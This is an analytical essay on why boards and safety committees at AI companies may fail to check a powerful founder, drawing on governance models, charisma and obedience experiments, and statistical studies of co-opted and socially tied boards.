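A stricter safety committee can end up stopping fewer releases. In an invented example, Okell, the founder of a company called Tarn, values the committee's advice at 10 and would lose 20 if it overruled her. She will share what she knows only if the chance that an informed committee overrules her is below 10 ÷ 20 = 50%. If the committee would overrule her 40% of the time, she tells it everything and it stops four releases in ten. If it would overrule her 60% of the time, she tells it nothing, and it may stop no releases if it has no other source of information.

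Adams and Ferreira conclude that a board friendly to management can be the best choice. That conclusion fits a board that mainly gives business advice better than it fits a safety committee. If Okell valued the committee's advice at only 1, she would talk freely only to a committee that overruled her less than 5% of the time, and such a committee would provide very little oversight.

Giving the jobs of advising and supervising to separate boards might help. Adams and Ferreira compare this two-board system, which is used in much of continental Europe, with the single board. An executive can speak more freely to advisers who don't supervise, but only if those advisers don't pass on what they hear. The supervisors would still need their own source of information.

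### A leader who seems hard to replace

A board can also give up some of its independence in a bargain. In *Endogenously Chosen Boards of Directors and Their Monitoring of the CEO*, Hermalin and Weisbach (1998) modelled directors who use a company's early results to update their opinion of the chief executive. They can replace him if the results are poor, but if the results are good they want to keep him, and he can bargain over his pay and over who fills vacant board seats. His bargaining power comes from seeming more able than possible successors.

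After the bargain, the directors decide how hard to look for further evidence of the chief executive's ability. Less independent directors look less hard, which the chief executive prefers because further evidence could lead them to dismiss him.

Directors concede some independence because a small reduction seems to do them almost no harm. They regard the board's present level of independence as about right, so a slightly friendlier board looks nearly as good, whereas every extra dollar of the leader's pay is a dollar lost. Suppose the directors' loss is the square of the distance from their ideal level of independence. Moving 0.1 away from that ideal gives them a loss of 0.01, while a pay rise of 0.1 gives them a loss of 0.1.

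The concessions can add up even if no board ever agrees to a change it considers large. Each new board regards its own composition as about right, so it sees the next small step as equally minor. Over five steps of 0.1, the successive boards would count a total loss of five times 0.1 squared, or 0.05. The original directors would have counted a loss of 0.5 squared, or 0.25, for the whole move, which is five times as much.

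The evidence on this bargain is mixed. *CEO Power and Board Dynamics* (Graham, Kim and Leary, 2017) found that board independence rose when a new chief executive arrived and then fell with tenure, as the model implies. But *How do Independent Boards Affect Shareholder Value* (Celentano, 2020) estimated a related model and found that most of the gains from bargaining went into chief executives' pay. Directors may therefore find it harder to give up independence than the simple arithmetic implies.

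Some AI companies have a trust or foundation that appoints directors, which should weaken the chief executive's bargaining position. But if the trustees ask which candidates the chief executive could work with, they are negotiating over appointments much as an ordinary board would.

### When the staff would leave too

A leader of ordinary ability can also be hard to replace if enough other people would leave as well. The following game is an illustration with invented numbers. Tarn's directors think that keeping Okell is worth 60 to the company's safety mission. A successor with the whole staff would be worth 100, but this value falls in proportion to q, the share of staff who leave. Dismissing Okell is therefore worthwhile only if

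**100(1 − q) > 60, or q < 0.4**

If 30% leave, the directors still gain by dismissing Okell, because 70 is more than 60. If 90% leave, roughly the share of OpenAI's staff who threatened to leave in 2023, only 10 remains, so the directors would keep her even if they were certain that a successor could do the job much better.

Each employee decides separately whether to stay, based on what she expects the others to do. If colleagues leave, an engineer's shares lose value and her work stalls. Suppose that staying is worth 10(1 − q) to her, where q is the share of the staff who leave, and that a rival offers her a job worth 5. She stays if she expects 20% of the staff to leave, because staying is then worth 8, but she takes the rival's offer if she expects 70% to leave, because staying is then worth 3.

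Her colleagues make the same calculation, so they will all stay if they expect one another to stay, and all leave if they expect a walkout. This holds whatever they think of Okell, so even an engineer who is glad to see Okell go may leave because she expects everyone else to.

Suppose 4 of the 10 comes from a pending share sale. How easily a walkout starts then depends on whether the sale would still go ahead after Okell's dismissal and how much the rival offers.

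| What happens after the dismissal | Value of staying if all colleagues stay | Value of the rival's offer | Leaving pays if the expected share of leavers is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| The share sale goes ahead without Okell | 10 | 5 | 50% |
| Investors cancel the sale | 6 | 5 | 17% |
| The sale goes ahead, but the rival offers more | 10 | 8 | 20% |
| Investors cancel the sale and the rival offers more | 6 | 8 | Leaving pays even if nobody else goes |

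A share sale gives staff a reason to stay if it would still go ahead after the dismissal, but pushes them towards leaving if it depends on Okell. A rival's job offer is especially persuasive if it covers the whole staff, because nobody then has to worry about the jobs running out.

A public letter can also change expectations. Signing is much easier than leaving, and the signatories hope the board will give in before they have to go, so the number of signatures may overstate how many people would really leave. But each new signature also gives everyone else more reason to expect a walkout, which can make people who were bluffing willing to leave.

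For the directors, dismissing Okell is thus closer to a gamble than a gradual loss. If a full walkout would leave nothing of value, the expected value of dismissal is 100 times the chance that the staff stay. Directors who care only about the average outcome would dismiss Okell if they thought a walkout less than 40% likely. More cautious directors would require a lower chance of a walkout.

The threat fails if the directors think badly enough of the company under its present leader. Suppose they value Tarn under Okell at only 5. If 90% of the staff left, the company would still be worth 10 to them, so they should dismiss her. If they think the company does more harm than good under her, they should dismiss her even if all the staff would leave.

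The calculation changes if Okell takes the staff to a rival with weaker oversight and they carry on the same work there, because dismissing her may then make the world less safe. Suppose moving the whole staff would do 50 points of harm to the mission. Dismissal is then worth 100(1 − q) − 50q. If 90% leave (q = 0.9), that comes to −35, which is worse than keeping Okell even for directors who value the company under her at 5. A board that cares about the public can therefore be easier to deter than one that cares only about its own company.

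The game also assumes that the company needs its employees. A walkout would be less of a threat to a company that had handed most of their work to AI systems.

### The superstar chief executive

*Superstar CEOs and Corporate Law* (Hamdani and Kastiel, 2023) applies similar reasoning to real companies. It tries to explain why some chief executives still ignore shareholders for years, even though shareholders in large American companies have gained so much power over the past few decades that some scholars think they no longer need much protection from the courts.

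Boards keep a chief executive they could dismiss, according to Hamdani and Kastiel, because of a widespread belief that only that person can produce outstanding returns. They cite Weber on charisma and, like him, don't require the belief to be true. Directors and investors will defer to the leader as long as they hold it.

Appointing more independent directors, the usual remedy, may not stop a board from deferring to its chief executive. Suppose a committee finds a promising candidate for the board and the chief executive objects. The directors may think that the chief executive knows better who would help the company, or that an unhappy chief executive would do more harm than the candidate would do good. Directors with no personal ties to the chief executive could reach either conclusion.

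Netflix is one of their main examples. Its co-founder and longtime chief executive, Reed Hastings, held less than 2% of the shares, so other shareholders could easily have outvoted him. From 2013 to 2020, 25 proposals to change the company's governance won majority support, but Netflix consistently disregarded the results. Shareholders kept re-electing Hastings, even in years when ISS, a firm that advises investors on how to vote, recommended withholding support. The company agreed to a more standard structure only in early 2022, after its share price fell sharply.

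For six years in a row, a majority of Oracle's voting shareholders opposed the pay of its founder, Larry Ellison, but voted at the same meetings to keep him on the board. Hamdani and Kastiel think the shareholders disliked the pay but didn't want to lose Ellison. The shareholders may also have thought the pay too minor to fight over, so the votes don't prove that they felt powerless.

This kind of power tends to disappear when investors lose faith in the leader, and it protects the leader only when the misconduct costs the company less than the leader seems to be worth. If people believe a chief executive accounts for 5% of a company's value, they will tolerate conduct that reduces that value by up to 5%.

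That limit does little to protect people outside the company. At a company worth $100 billion, the 5% comes to $5 billion. Shareholders who think only of their own returns would tolerate a decision that cost the company $1 billion, even if it cost the public $50 billion. Hamdani and Kastiel therefore warn against relying on ordinary corporate governance to protect outsiders. A board with a duty to a public mission would have to consider the public's $50 billion loss too, but it would still need staff and investors willing to carry on without the leader.

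In January 2024, Delaware's Court of Chancery quoted Hamdani and Kastiel's definition of a superstar CEO when it found that Elon Musk was a controlling shareholder of Tesla for the purposes of his pay award (Oxford Law Blogs, 2025). Courts examine a controlling shareholder's dealings with the company more closely. Hamdani and Kastiel are wary of special rules for superstar CEOs because no clear test distinguishes them from chief executives who are merely good at the job.

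### How irreplaceable leaders really are

These arguments are stronger if leaders really are hard to replace. Researchers have studied this through how share prices react when a chief executive suddenly dies or goes into hospital. In the evidence Hamdani and Kastiel review, share prices tend to fall more when the chief executive is young and fairly new, or when the industry depends heavily on skilled people. Shareholders gain on average, often by a lot, when older, long-serving and entrenched chief executives suddenly depart. Companies also tend to do better under their founders, but this advantage disappears as the companies mature.

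AI companies grow fast and depend on scarce researchers, so losing a founder might hurt them more than it would hurt companies in most other industries. But share prices reflect what investors expect, and investors may have accepted the same story about the founder as everyone else.

A leader's bargaining power depends on how they compare with possible successors, so leaders can increase it by keeping able deputies out of the board's view. They can also steer the company into projects that would be worth less under anyone else, a tactic that the economists Andrei Shleifer and Robert Vishny described in 1989. Companies sometimes reinforce the impression that a leader is hard to replace. Tesla has told investors in public filings that it is "highly dependent" on Musk and that losing him could hurt its business and share price. Such a warning may be accurate, but it also gives directors an official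 reason to be cautious about dismissing the leader.

In the exit-threat game, Okell's ability hardly matters. She is irreplaceable only as long as the staff expect one another to follow her, and she would become replaceable as soon as that expectation changed. Directors therefore can't tell from evidence of a leader's talent alone whether they could safely dismiss that leader. They would also need to know whether employees expect their colleagues to follow the leader, which is much harder to find out, especially if asking would reveal the plan.

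All these models also simplify the directors, who may care about their own reputations as well as the company. *Biased Boards* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2024) notes that some chief executives consider their boards too aggressive for this reason, and cites OpenAI's quickly reversed dismissal of Altman as an extreme example of an antagonistic relationship. A director who fears blame might act too early or too late.

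A model can show that sensible directors might leave a leader in place without anyone breaking a rule, but not that this happened at a particular company, because different causes can lead to the same visible result. Changing one condition at a time would be more informative. If a safety committee starts refusing releases once it has its own testers, it probably lacked the information to refuse them before. If it starts only when the staff's shares no longer depend on the leader staying, the threat of a walkout was the likelier obstacle. If neither change makes a difference, the directors may simply agree with the leader.

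## Experiments on charisma, obedience and silence in groups

Experimenters can change one condition at a time, which is rarely possible with a real board. They can have the same actor deliver the same message in two styles, or add a dissenter to one group but not another, and compare what people do. But the experiments are less realistic. Most participants in the experiments below were students or temporary workers who barely knew one another. The sessions were short, bad decisions had minor consequences, and no participant was overseeing an AI company. The results can show that a mechanism exists, but surveys of real directors are a better guide to how common it is in boardrooms.

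### What a charismatic speech does

In *Just Words?*, Antonakis, d'Adda and colleagues (2022) tested whether a charismatic speech changes what people do when a task takes effort. They treated charisma as a set of techniques that an actor can learn, including metaphors, stories, rhetorical questions, gestures and a lively voice.

In 2013 a children's hospital in Birmingham, England, needed about 30,000 fundraising letters put into envelopes. The researchers hired temporary workers, who did not know they were in an experiment. Before the workers took the letters home, an actor gave them a five-minute talk about the campaign. One group heard a plain version and another heard a charismatic version with much the same content. Both earned a flat £28.40. A third group heard the plain version but could earn an extra 12p for every envelope after the first 220.

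Workers who heard the plain speech returned 231 envelopes on average, compared with 271 (17% more) for those who heard the charismatic speech and 278 for those offered the bonus. The effect of the charismatic speech is large but uncertain, because only 106 workers took part, in 15 sessions. If workers in the same session influenced one another, a gap this large would arise by chance about 5.6% of the time, just above the usual 5% threshold.

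This has both good and bad implications for oversight. The job included checking every letter for printing faults, and spot checks found no drop in quality. A founder who speaks movingly about careful testing might therefore get more of it.

Antonakis and colleagues also showed videos of the speeches to about 300 people online. The viewers found the charismatic version more charismatic, but they did not consider the job more meaningful or report different emotions. If the workers reacted the same way, they worked harder without changing their view of the work, so the speech did not clearly shape their wants in the way Lukes described.

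The researchers then ran a cooperation game with students in Lausanne. Each member of a group of four received 20 points per round and could keep them or put them in a common pool. Every point in the pool paid 0.4 points to each member, so a player's payoff was

**20 − own contribution + 0.4 × the group's total contribution**

If all four contributed everything, each ended up with 32 points instead of 20. But a player who kept everything while the other three contributed got 44. Before the first of ten rounds, the students watched an actor urge them to contribute.

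| How students watched the speech | Students | Average contribution, plain speech | Average contribution, charismatic speech |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alone | 436, including some who saw no speech | 10.1 | 11.2 |
| Alone, with contributions also earning money for a children's hospital | 300 | 13.6 | 13.9 |
| Together, with the same hospital donations | 228 | 13.6 | 16.1 |

The difference was statistically significant only among students who watched together, where it was about 19%. They watched in silence, so they could not have talked one another into cooperating. In a separate study, adding charismatic techniques to written messages had no effect. A founder's speech to the assembled staff may therefore have more effect than the same words in a memo. But the evidence that watching together mattered is weak, because the difference between the charisma effects in the two hospital versions was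 significant only at the 10% level.

The speech that students watched together also had a delayed effect. Groups that saw the charismatic version contributed only slightly more in the first round, and the gap became significant from the third round, as the other groups' cooperation declined faster. Students' initial expectations of one another did not differ significantly between the two versions either. The researchers think charisma gave the groups a shared identity, which helped them keep cooperating.

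This matters for whether an oversight body can survive the consequences of acting. A shared identity could keep employees committed to a walkout even after some begin to doubt that the others will join. It could equally help staff stay together under a successor, if they identify more with the company's mission than with its founder.

Later research supports a general effect of charisma on effort. Antonakis and colleagues cite an experiment in which charisma increased effort on a mental task, and a meta-analysis that found a moderate effect across many settings. They also cite a 2017 experiment by d'Adda and others, in which letting leaders communicate with their followers often led to more cheating. Evidently, leaders can also direct effort towards bad ends.

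### Investors who pay and followers who hide their feelings

A board that dismisses its chief executive also needs investors to stay. Flynn and Staw (2004), in *Lend me your wallets*, found that shares in companies with charismatic leaders rose more than shares in comparable companies, even after adjusting for differences in performance. The comparison cannot rule out that people call leaders charismatic because their companies' shares are rising.

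Flynn and Staw also ran an experiment in which they varied how prominent a leader's charisma was and how hard it would be to turn the company around. *Lend me your wallets* reports that charismatic appeals led people to invest more, especially when a turnaround looked difficult. Giving participants stock made the appeals more effective.

Both conditions can occur at an AI company. The board may have the most reason to replace a leader when the company is in trouble, and many employees hold shares. Weber expected followers to desert a charismatic leader who kept failing, which seems to suggest the opposite. The two are compatible if charisma protects a leader at the start of a crisis but wears off when no recovery comes. A one-off experiment cannot show how long that takes.

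Charisma may also make it harder for overseers to notice that something is wrong. *The awestruck effect* (Menges, Kilduff and colleagues, 2015) used experiments and field work across three studies and found that followers of charismatic leaders suppressed outward signs of emotion. Leaders who paid attention to their followers as individuals did not have this effect, and Cambridge Judge Business School (2015) reports that they tended to encourage emotional expression.

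According to TED's *The dark side of charisma*, people who imagined having a highly charismatic boss hid their reactions whether the outcome was good or bad, so fear of delivering bad news does not fully explain why they held back. Awe could therefore deprive an oversight body of information without anyone intending to conceal a problem. A committee member who watches engineers present their results to an admired founder may see calm faces and conclude that nobody is worried.

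Hiding a feeling is very different from hiding a test result. The engineers could look calm in the meeting and still send the committee their concerns in writing. More recent work has not shown that one kind of hiding leads to the other. Cambridge Judge Business School's *The power and peril of charismatic leadership* describes a 2025 framework in which Menges and others note the lack of systematic research on awe in organisations. The framework provides concepts to test rather than new experimental results.

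### Leaders who talk too much

Members of a safety committee often know different things. One may understand the test results, another the law, and a third what competitors are doing. The committee can reach the right decision only if its members share what they know.

In *When Power Makes Others Speechless* (2013), Tost, Gino and Larrick studied teams in this position. They made some leaders feel powerful by asking them to write four or five sentences about a time when they had power over someone. The teams then worked on a problem that required them to pool information. In one study they planned a simulated climb of Everest, and in the others they solved a murder mystery or chose a chief financial officer.

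| Task | Teams compared | Leader's share of the talking, powerful / neutral | Team result, powerful / neutral |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everest climb | 20 | 33% / 19% | 59% / 76% of goals achieved |
| Murder mystery | 24 | 42% / 33% | 3 of 12 / 9 of 12 teams correct |
| Choosing a finance chief | 18 | 35% / 24% | 0 of 9 / 5 of 9 teams correct |

Teams whose leaders felt powerful also described their leaders or their discussions as less open. In the murder mystery, these teams learned of four of the eight clues that only one member had received, compared with five in the other teams.

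In another 24 teams in the mystery study, the person who did the writing exercise had no "LEADER" name tag. Feeling powerful still made these people seem more domineering, but they did not talk significantly more, and their teams did about as well as the others. Tost and colleagues concluded that teammates gave way only to someone with a formal title. That would be a reason not to let a chief executive chair the safety committee, even if everyone considers them open-minded.

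In the hiring study, the problem disappeared when the materials reminded leaders that every member had something unique to contribute. With that reminder, 50% of teams under one kind of leader and 60% under the other chose the best candidate. A chair could copy this with little effort by asking each member to speak before the chief executive does.

These results call for caution because the effects are extremely large for such a small intervention. In the Everest study, a few sentences written the day before were associated with a difference in talking of nearly three standard deviations. The groups were also small, and the talking figures came from participants' own estimates.

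The paper's data are also open to question. In 2021 Gino was accused of fabricating data in at least four other studies, and Harvard revoked her tenure in 2025. She denies the allegations. Data Colada, the research blog that published the evidence, did not include this paper among the four it challenged. But on Many Co-Authors, a website that records who collected the data for Gino's papers, her co-authors say she helped collect the data for all three studies in this one. The site publishes such answers without checking them.

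Gino sued Harvard over its handling of the case. *Federal Judge Dismisses Former HBS Professor Francesca Gino’s Claims, Averting Trial* (Chavez, 2026) reported that a judge ruled for Harvard on all eight claims in November 2026. Gino has since asked him to reconsider the breach of contract claim (Chavez and Devine Guzmán, 2026, *Former HBS Professor Francesca Gino Asks Court to Reconsider Ruling*). None of this shows that the data on powerful leaders are wrong, but the idea that a dominant leader silences a committee needs support from a team unconnected to the original before anyone relies on these figures.

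### Power and honesty

*Leader Corruption Depends on Power and Testosterone* (Bendahan et al., 2015) tested whether choosing an honest leader would avoid these problems, using games played for real money. Leaders decided how much to pay themselves and their followers, and could take more for themselves by accepting a smaller total for the group. The researchers varied how many followers each leader had and how many options the leader could choose from.

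Among 478 participants, leaders with more followers made more selfish decisions, as did leaders with more options. A second experiment followed 240 participants over several rounds. People who scored higher on honesty behaved better at first, but honesty did not protect them from the effect of power. Selfish decisions were most common among leaders with both high power and high testosterone, though this more specific finding would need to be replicated.

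The result on options is relevant to an oversight board's formal authority, because a board that can take the most harmful choices away from a leader depends less on having judged the leader's character correctly. But the games had simple payoffs, and everyone could see which choice was selfish. A founder who releases a risky AI model may sincerely believe the release will benefit the public, so a board also has to decide whether that belief is right.

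### What helps people refuse

In the early 1960s, the psychologist Stanley Milgram studied how far people would obey an authority. He told volunteers at Yale that they were helping with research on learning. An experimenter ordered them to give another man increasingly strong electric shocks whenever he made a mistake. The shocks were fake and the man was an actor, but the volunteers were not told. In one standard version, 26 of 40 went all the way to 450 volts.

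Milgram then changed who else was in the room. In one variation, the volunteer worked with two actors posing as volunteers, who refused to continue at different points. Only 4 of 40 volunteers went on to the maximum voltage. In another, two experimenters gave the orders, and at 150 volts one told the volunteer to stop while the other said to continue. None of the 20 volunteers reached the maximum, and nearly all stopped as soon as the experimenters disagreed.

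The economist Randall Morck (2008) applied these results to boards in *Behavioral Finance in Corporate Governance*. Economists usually worry that managers are not loyal enough to the people they serve. Morck argued that directors can also be too loyal to the chief executive, because obeying feels like doing their duty. That would explain why capable directors fail to ask obvious questions even when they have little to gain from silence.

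Courts, parliaments and universities all give someone the job of disagreeing, and Morck wanted boards to do the same. Independent directors could act like the peers who refused to obey in Milgram's experiments. An independent chair could act as a rival authority, and committees could meet without the chief executive. These reforms, which are relevant to the independence of an oversight body, aim to make it easier for directors to use judgement they already have.

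Milgram's results suggest that the doubting member of Tarn's safety committee would find it much easier to vote no if someone else had already objected. An independent chair who opened the meeting with the case for delay might change that member's vote without giving him any new information.

A later replication makes this less certain. Jerry Burger (2009) repeated the experiment but stopped it at 150 volts for ethical reasons. In the basic version, 70% of participants were ready to continue, not far below Milgram's figure at the same point. When participants first saw another person refuse, 63% were still ready to continue, and the difference was not statistically significant. This does not directly contradict Milgram's result, because Burger used one refusing peer instead of two and stopped early, but it suggests that a single dissenting director may not be enough.

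Researchers also disagree about why people obeyed. Archival research by Gina Perry and colleagues (2020) found that volunteers who believed the shocks were real were more likely to stop, so the headline figures may exaggerate people's willingness to cause harm. The psychologists Alexander Haslam and Stephen Reicher argue that those who continued did so because they identified with the experimenter's scientific mission and thought they were helping with something worthwhile, not because they were blindly obeying orders.

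That explanation fits a company with a strong sense of mission better than blind obedience does. It also changes how a dissenter should argue. Directors who believe the founder is serving humanity may dismiss an objection that merely cites procedure, but take seriously one showing that the release would endanger the mission they share.

Morck's comparison is also weak because a board legally outranks its chief executive, whereas Milgram's volunteers had no authority over the experimenter. Directors can also postpone a vote and take advice, which the volunteers could not. His explanation therefore works only where the chief executive already has authority over the board in practice. Morck acknowledged that evidence for independent directors and chairs was scarce, and suggested that many who count as independent on paper still have ties to the chief executive. If so, a company could adopt all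 his reforms and still have no director willing to object first.

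## Statistical studies of powerful chief executives and their boards

Economists can test Morck's suspicion about nominally independent directors with data from listed American companies, which must disclose who sits on the board, when each director joined and what the chief executive earns. Studies of these records cover thousands of real decisions about jobs and money, so they avoid the main weakness of the experiments. But nobody assigns boards to companies at random. Adams, Hermalin and Weisbach (2008) stress in *The Role of Boards of Directors in Corporate Governance* that who sits on a board and what the board does influence each other. If successful chief executives gain a say over appointments, as the Hermalin-Weisbach bargaining model implies, a friendly board may result from good performance rather than cause lenient supervision.

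### How researchers measure power

No database records how far directors defer to a leader, so researchers count things that should go along with deference.

| Measure | What researchers count | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Titles | Whether the chief executive also chairs the board, founded the company or is the only executive on the board | A leader with modest titles whom everyone obeys |
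| Co-option | The share of directors who joined after the chief executive took office | New directors whom the chief executive did not want |
| Social ties | Shared universities, home regions, military service or employers | Whether the two people like each other |
| Fame | Awards from business magazines | Admiration inside the company |
| Charisma | Ratings by people who know the chief executive | Whether the raters are only reacting to the company's success |

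### Directors who arrived after the chief executive

Coles, Daniel and Naveen studied companies in the S&P 1500, an index of large, medium and small American firms, from 1996 to 2010 in *Co-opted Boards* (2014). For each company and year they calculated co-option, the share of directors who joined the board after the chief executive took office. The average was 47%. By the usual legal and financial tests, 69% of directors were independent, and the two measures were almost unrelated. For example, a new chief executive might inherit ten directors, seven of them independent. If four of the seven retire over the next six years and other independent directors replace them, the board is still 70% independent, but co-option has risen from 0 to 40% and only three of the independent directors joined before the chief executive.

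Coles and colleagues first looked at dismissals. Companies often describe a dismissal as a voluntary departure, so the researchers treated every chief executive who left before the age of 60 as having been forced out. This rule also counts people who fell ill or found a better job. A chief executive is normally more likely to leave when the company's shares do worse against the market. The researchers' measure of the strength of this link was 1.33 at a company with average co-option, 0.48 when co-option was one standard deviation (0.32) higher, and 0.09 when the whole board had arrived after the chief executive.

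Co-opted boards do still part with their leaders. In the same estimates, departures before age 60 were more common overall where co-option was high, perhaps partly because co-option builds up during a chief executive's time in office and peaks just before the end. But those departures had much less to do with share performance than departures where co-option was low.

A one-standard-deviation increase in co-option was also associated with 7% higher chief executive pay, or about $345,000 a year, although pay was no more closely tied to results. Capital spending was 3% higher, but this difference disappeared when the researchers compared companies with others in their industry instead of with themselves in other years.

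Independent directors who joined after the chief executive seemed to supervise no better than co-opted directors with obvious ties to the company. Independent directors who joined before the chief executive were associated with lower chief executive pay and a closer link between poor returns and the chief executive's departure. These earlier directors made up only about a third of the average board.

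To better separate cause from correlation, Coles and colleagues used a 2002 rule change, when the New York Stock Exchange and NASDAQ began to require that most of a listed company's directors be independent. Companies that fell short appointed new directors, which raised co-option regardless of the chief executive's record. The result for pay remained strong, but the result for dismissal was significant only at the 10% level, and the result for investment was not statistically significant. The same reforms also changed much else about how boards worked, which the researchers had to control for statistically. The study therefore gives fairly good evidence that co-option raises pay, and weaker evidence that it protects a leader's job, the effect that matters more for capture.

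The measure is awkward to apply to AI companies whose founder has always been chief executive. Every director joined after the founder, so co-option is 100% from the first day and can never change. By this measure, directors elected by Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust are as co-opted as any Dario Amodei might choose himself. For founder-led companies, it would make more sense to ask who chose each director and whether the founder could have blocked the choice.

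Later research has reached both favourable and unfavourable conclusions about co-opted boards. Miah (2025), summarising a study written with colleagues, reports that such boards are associated with more takeover defences, higher pay for managers and poorer financial results. The association was weaker at companies with better governance and more women on the board and in management. Takeover defences are a bad sign if one thinks shareholders need protection from managers, but they might be welcome at a company with a safety mission, because in Hart and Zingales's account the threat of a takeover pushes a board towards "amoral drift".

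*The bright side of co‐opted boards* reports more innovation at companies with co-opted boards, an effect that came mainly from co-opted independent directors. Pay and dismissal again depended less on results, but the researchers saw this as an advantage because managers who will not lose their jobs over one failed project are freer to try risky ones. *Two Decades of Board Co-Option Research*, a review of the field, found support for both readings. They need not conflict, since tolerance of failure can be useful in research even though a safety committee has to consider failures that harm other people.

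### Friends, appointees and fraud

A director who owes the chief executive nothing may still be a friend. Hwang and Kim (2009), in *It pays to have friends*, looked for social ties between directors and chief executives at the 100 largest American companies between 1996 and 2005. They checked whether each director shared the chief executive's university, branch of military service, region of origin, field of study or industry. They counted a director as socially tied if the two had at least two of these in common, or one plus a close mutual contact.

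By the conventional definition, 87% of the boards had an independent majority. Only 62% did once Hwang and Kim stopped counting directors with social ties to the chief executive as independent. At the drug distributor Cardinal Health in 2000, ten of the thirteen directors were conventionally independent, but only five of those ten had no such ties. One of the other five came from the chief executive's home town, had attended the same university and had given the chief executive's son a job.

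Boards that passed both tests paid their chief executives about $3.3 million a year less, when the average was $12.8 million. They also tied pay and dismissal more closely to performance. Conventional independence alone made no significant difference to pay. A complicated company might need both a friendly board and an expensive chief executive, which would produce the same pay gap without favoritism. But the extra pay was also followed by worse results, which is hard to explain if the company was paying for talent.

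Shared background is only a stand-in for friendship, and the study still compares companies that chose their own boards. *External Networking* (Fracassi and Tate, 2012) provides a better test. It first gives innocent reasons for recruiting directors through the chief executive's contacts: doing so saves time and brings inside knowledge of the candidates, and an executive may confide more in friends. It then examines companies where a director had died or retired, which changes the number of ties for reasons that usually have little to do with the company's prospects. Ties to the chief executive lowered the company's value, especially where other checks on management were weak.

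Fraud is harder to study, because researchers see only the frauds that somebody uncovers. The share of companies that get caught is

**share that commit fraud × share of frauds that come to light**

Suppose 10% of companies commit fraud and half of the frauds come to light, so 5% of companies get caught. If loyal colleagues make fraud twice as common and half as likely to be detected, 20% of companies commit fraud and a quarter of the frauds come to light, so 5% of companies still get caught. Anyone who counted only the frauds that came to light would conclude that loyalty had no effect.

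Khanna, Kim and Lu (2015), in *CEO Connectedness and Corporate Fraud*, estimated the likelihood of fraud separately from the likelihood of its detection. Where chief executives had appointed more of the top managers and directors around them, fraud was more likely and detection less likely. These chief executives were also less likely to lose their jobs when a fraud was discovered. Estimating the two likelihoods separately depends on assumptions about what affects one but not the other. A dishonest chief executive may also deliberately choose compliant colleagues. The appointments would then be a means of committing the fraud rather than its cause, though they would still be worth an overseer's attention.

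Long (2015), in *CEO Connectedness and Corporate Fraud (Digest Summary)*, notes that connections through universities, clubs or earlier jobs had no significant effect on fraud. This seems to conflict with Hwang and Kim's results, but helping to conceal a crime is much more serious than overpaying an old friend. It may also matter that an appointee owes the leader a job, unlike someone who merely went to the same university.

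Even a truly independent board gets most of its information from executives. Kim and Lu (2016), in *Are Executive Suite Independence and Board Independence Interrelated?*, found that when new rules forced companies to make their boards more independent, chief executives became more closely connected to their top managers, through appointments and existing friendships. This did not happen at companies that had added directors with social ties to the chief executive, so leaders who lose friends on the board seem to replace them with friends in management. Because a regulator forced the change, this is better evidence of cause than a simple comparison of companies would be.

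The closer ties were, however, associated with better operating performance at companies that outsiders found hard to learn about, possibly because a complicated business runs better when its managers trust one another. AI companies are among the hardest for outsiders to understand. A safety committee at one of them could therefore face a management team that works well together and tells the committee very little.

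### What supervision costs a director socially

Directors also face social pressure from one another. In *Keeping Directors In Line* (2003), the management scholars James Westphal and Poonam Khanna surveyed directors and chief executives at Forbes 500 companies and compared the answers with records of which directors had taken part in four kinds of reform that limited managers' power. Directors who had taken part in these reforms on one board experienced more "social distancing" on their other boards, where colleagues left them out of informal meetings and paid less attention to what they said. High-status directors largely escaped this treatment.

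Directors who had recently been shunned were less likely to back such reforms again, and so were those who had only seen it happen to someone else. The order of events supports the idea that shunning deters people. However, some directors may simply be abrasive, and colleagues may have avoided them for their manners rather than their votes. If the finding carries over, a safety committee would be better off with members whose reputations are already secure than with promising people who hope for more board seats.

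Westphal and another colleague, Ithai Stern, studied how directors get those seats. According to Women in Management Review's *Conformity, flattery, and favors, more than competence, make for influence in world* (2007), the two researchers asked 760 outside directors at 300 companies how often they complimented each fellow director, did favours or criticised management's proposals. Two years later, 169 of the directors had gained a seat on a board where one of those fellow directors was chief executive or sat on the nominating committee.

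A couple of extra compliments, one more favour and one fewer disagreement over strategy in a year raised a director's chance of gaining another board seat by more than 70%. Giving advice seven times a year instead of twice raised it by about 30%, while monitoring management lowered it. Only 15% of the women and 14% of the ethnic-minority directors gained a seat, compared with 22% of the whole group. Flattery helped them less than it helped white men, and monitoring reduced their chances more. The researchers controlled for friendship, experience and social status, but relied on directors' own accounts of their behaviour.

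None of these directors sat on a nonprofit board, like the one that controls OpenAI. Westphal speculated in Stanford Social Innovation Review's *Butter Your Way to the Top* that the result would hold on nonprofit boards too, since people everywhere like to be liked and feel obliged to return favours.

Both studies are about as close as statistical research comes to measuring soft power, but neither is very close. A director who stays quiet for fear of being left out, or in the hope of another appointment, is responding to a penalty or a reward, which is closer to resource dependence than to admiration.

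The age of these studies is also a problem. Chu and Davis (2016) showed that for most of the twentieth century a small "inner circle" of directors linked nearly every major American company. After 2000, companies stopped favouring well-connected board candidates, and the circle disappeared. Older findings about how the corporate elite kept its members in line may therefore no longer hold. AI investors and researchers arguably form a small circle of their own, but someone would have to study it before applying the earlier results.

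Other evidence suggests that standing up to managers can even help a director's career. Coles and Hoi (2003) studied a Pennsylvania law that protected companies from takeovers unless their boards opted out. Directors whose boards rejected all the protections were about three times as likely to gain seats on other boards as directors whose boards kept the protections. Boards apparently differ in the kind of director they want, and a compliant board will tend to recruit more compliant people.

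### Fame and charisma

In *Superstar CEOs* (2009), Ulrike Malmendier and Geoffrey Tate studied what happens after a chief executive wins an award from the business press. Winners tend to be at a peak, so their results would tend to worsen the next year even if awards had no effect. Malmendier and Tate therefore compared winners with chief executives who had not won but whose record and company made them seem equally likely to win.

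The winners did worse after the award than this group, and worse than they had done before it. Yet their pay rose, in absolute terms and relative to their own top managers. They spent more time writing books and sitting on other companies' boards, and their companies more often manipulated reported earnings. These problems were greatest where shareholders had few rights. The comparison is imperfect because judges may have noticed something about the winners that the data did not contain. But an award changes little besides a leader's public standing, so this is unusually direct evidence on how leaders can gain power through public narrative.

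In *CEO Charisma, Compensation, and Firm Performance*, Henry Tosi and colleagues (2004) found that more charismatic chief executives were paid more, but their companies did not perform better overall. Charisma was associated with higher shareholder returns only when the business environment was uncertain. This fits Flynn and Staw's experiment, in which charismatic appeals attracted the most money when a turnaround looked difficult. AI companies also face a lot of uncertainty.

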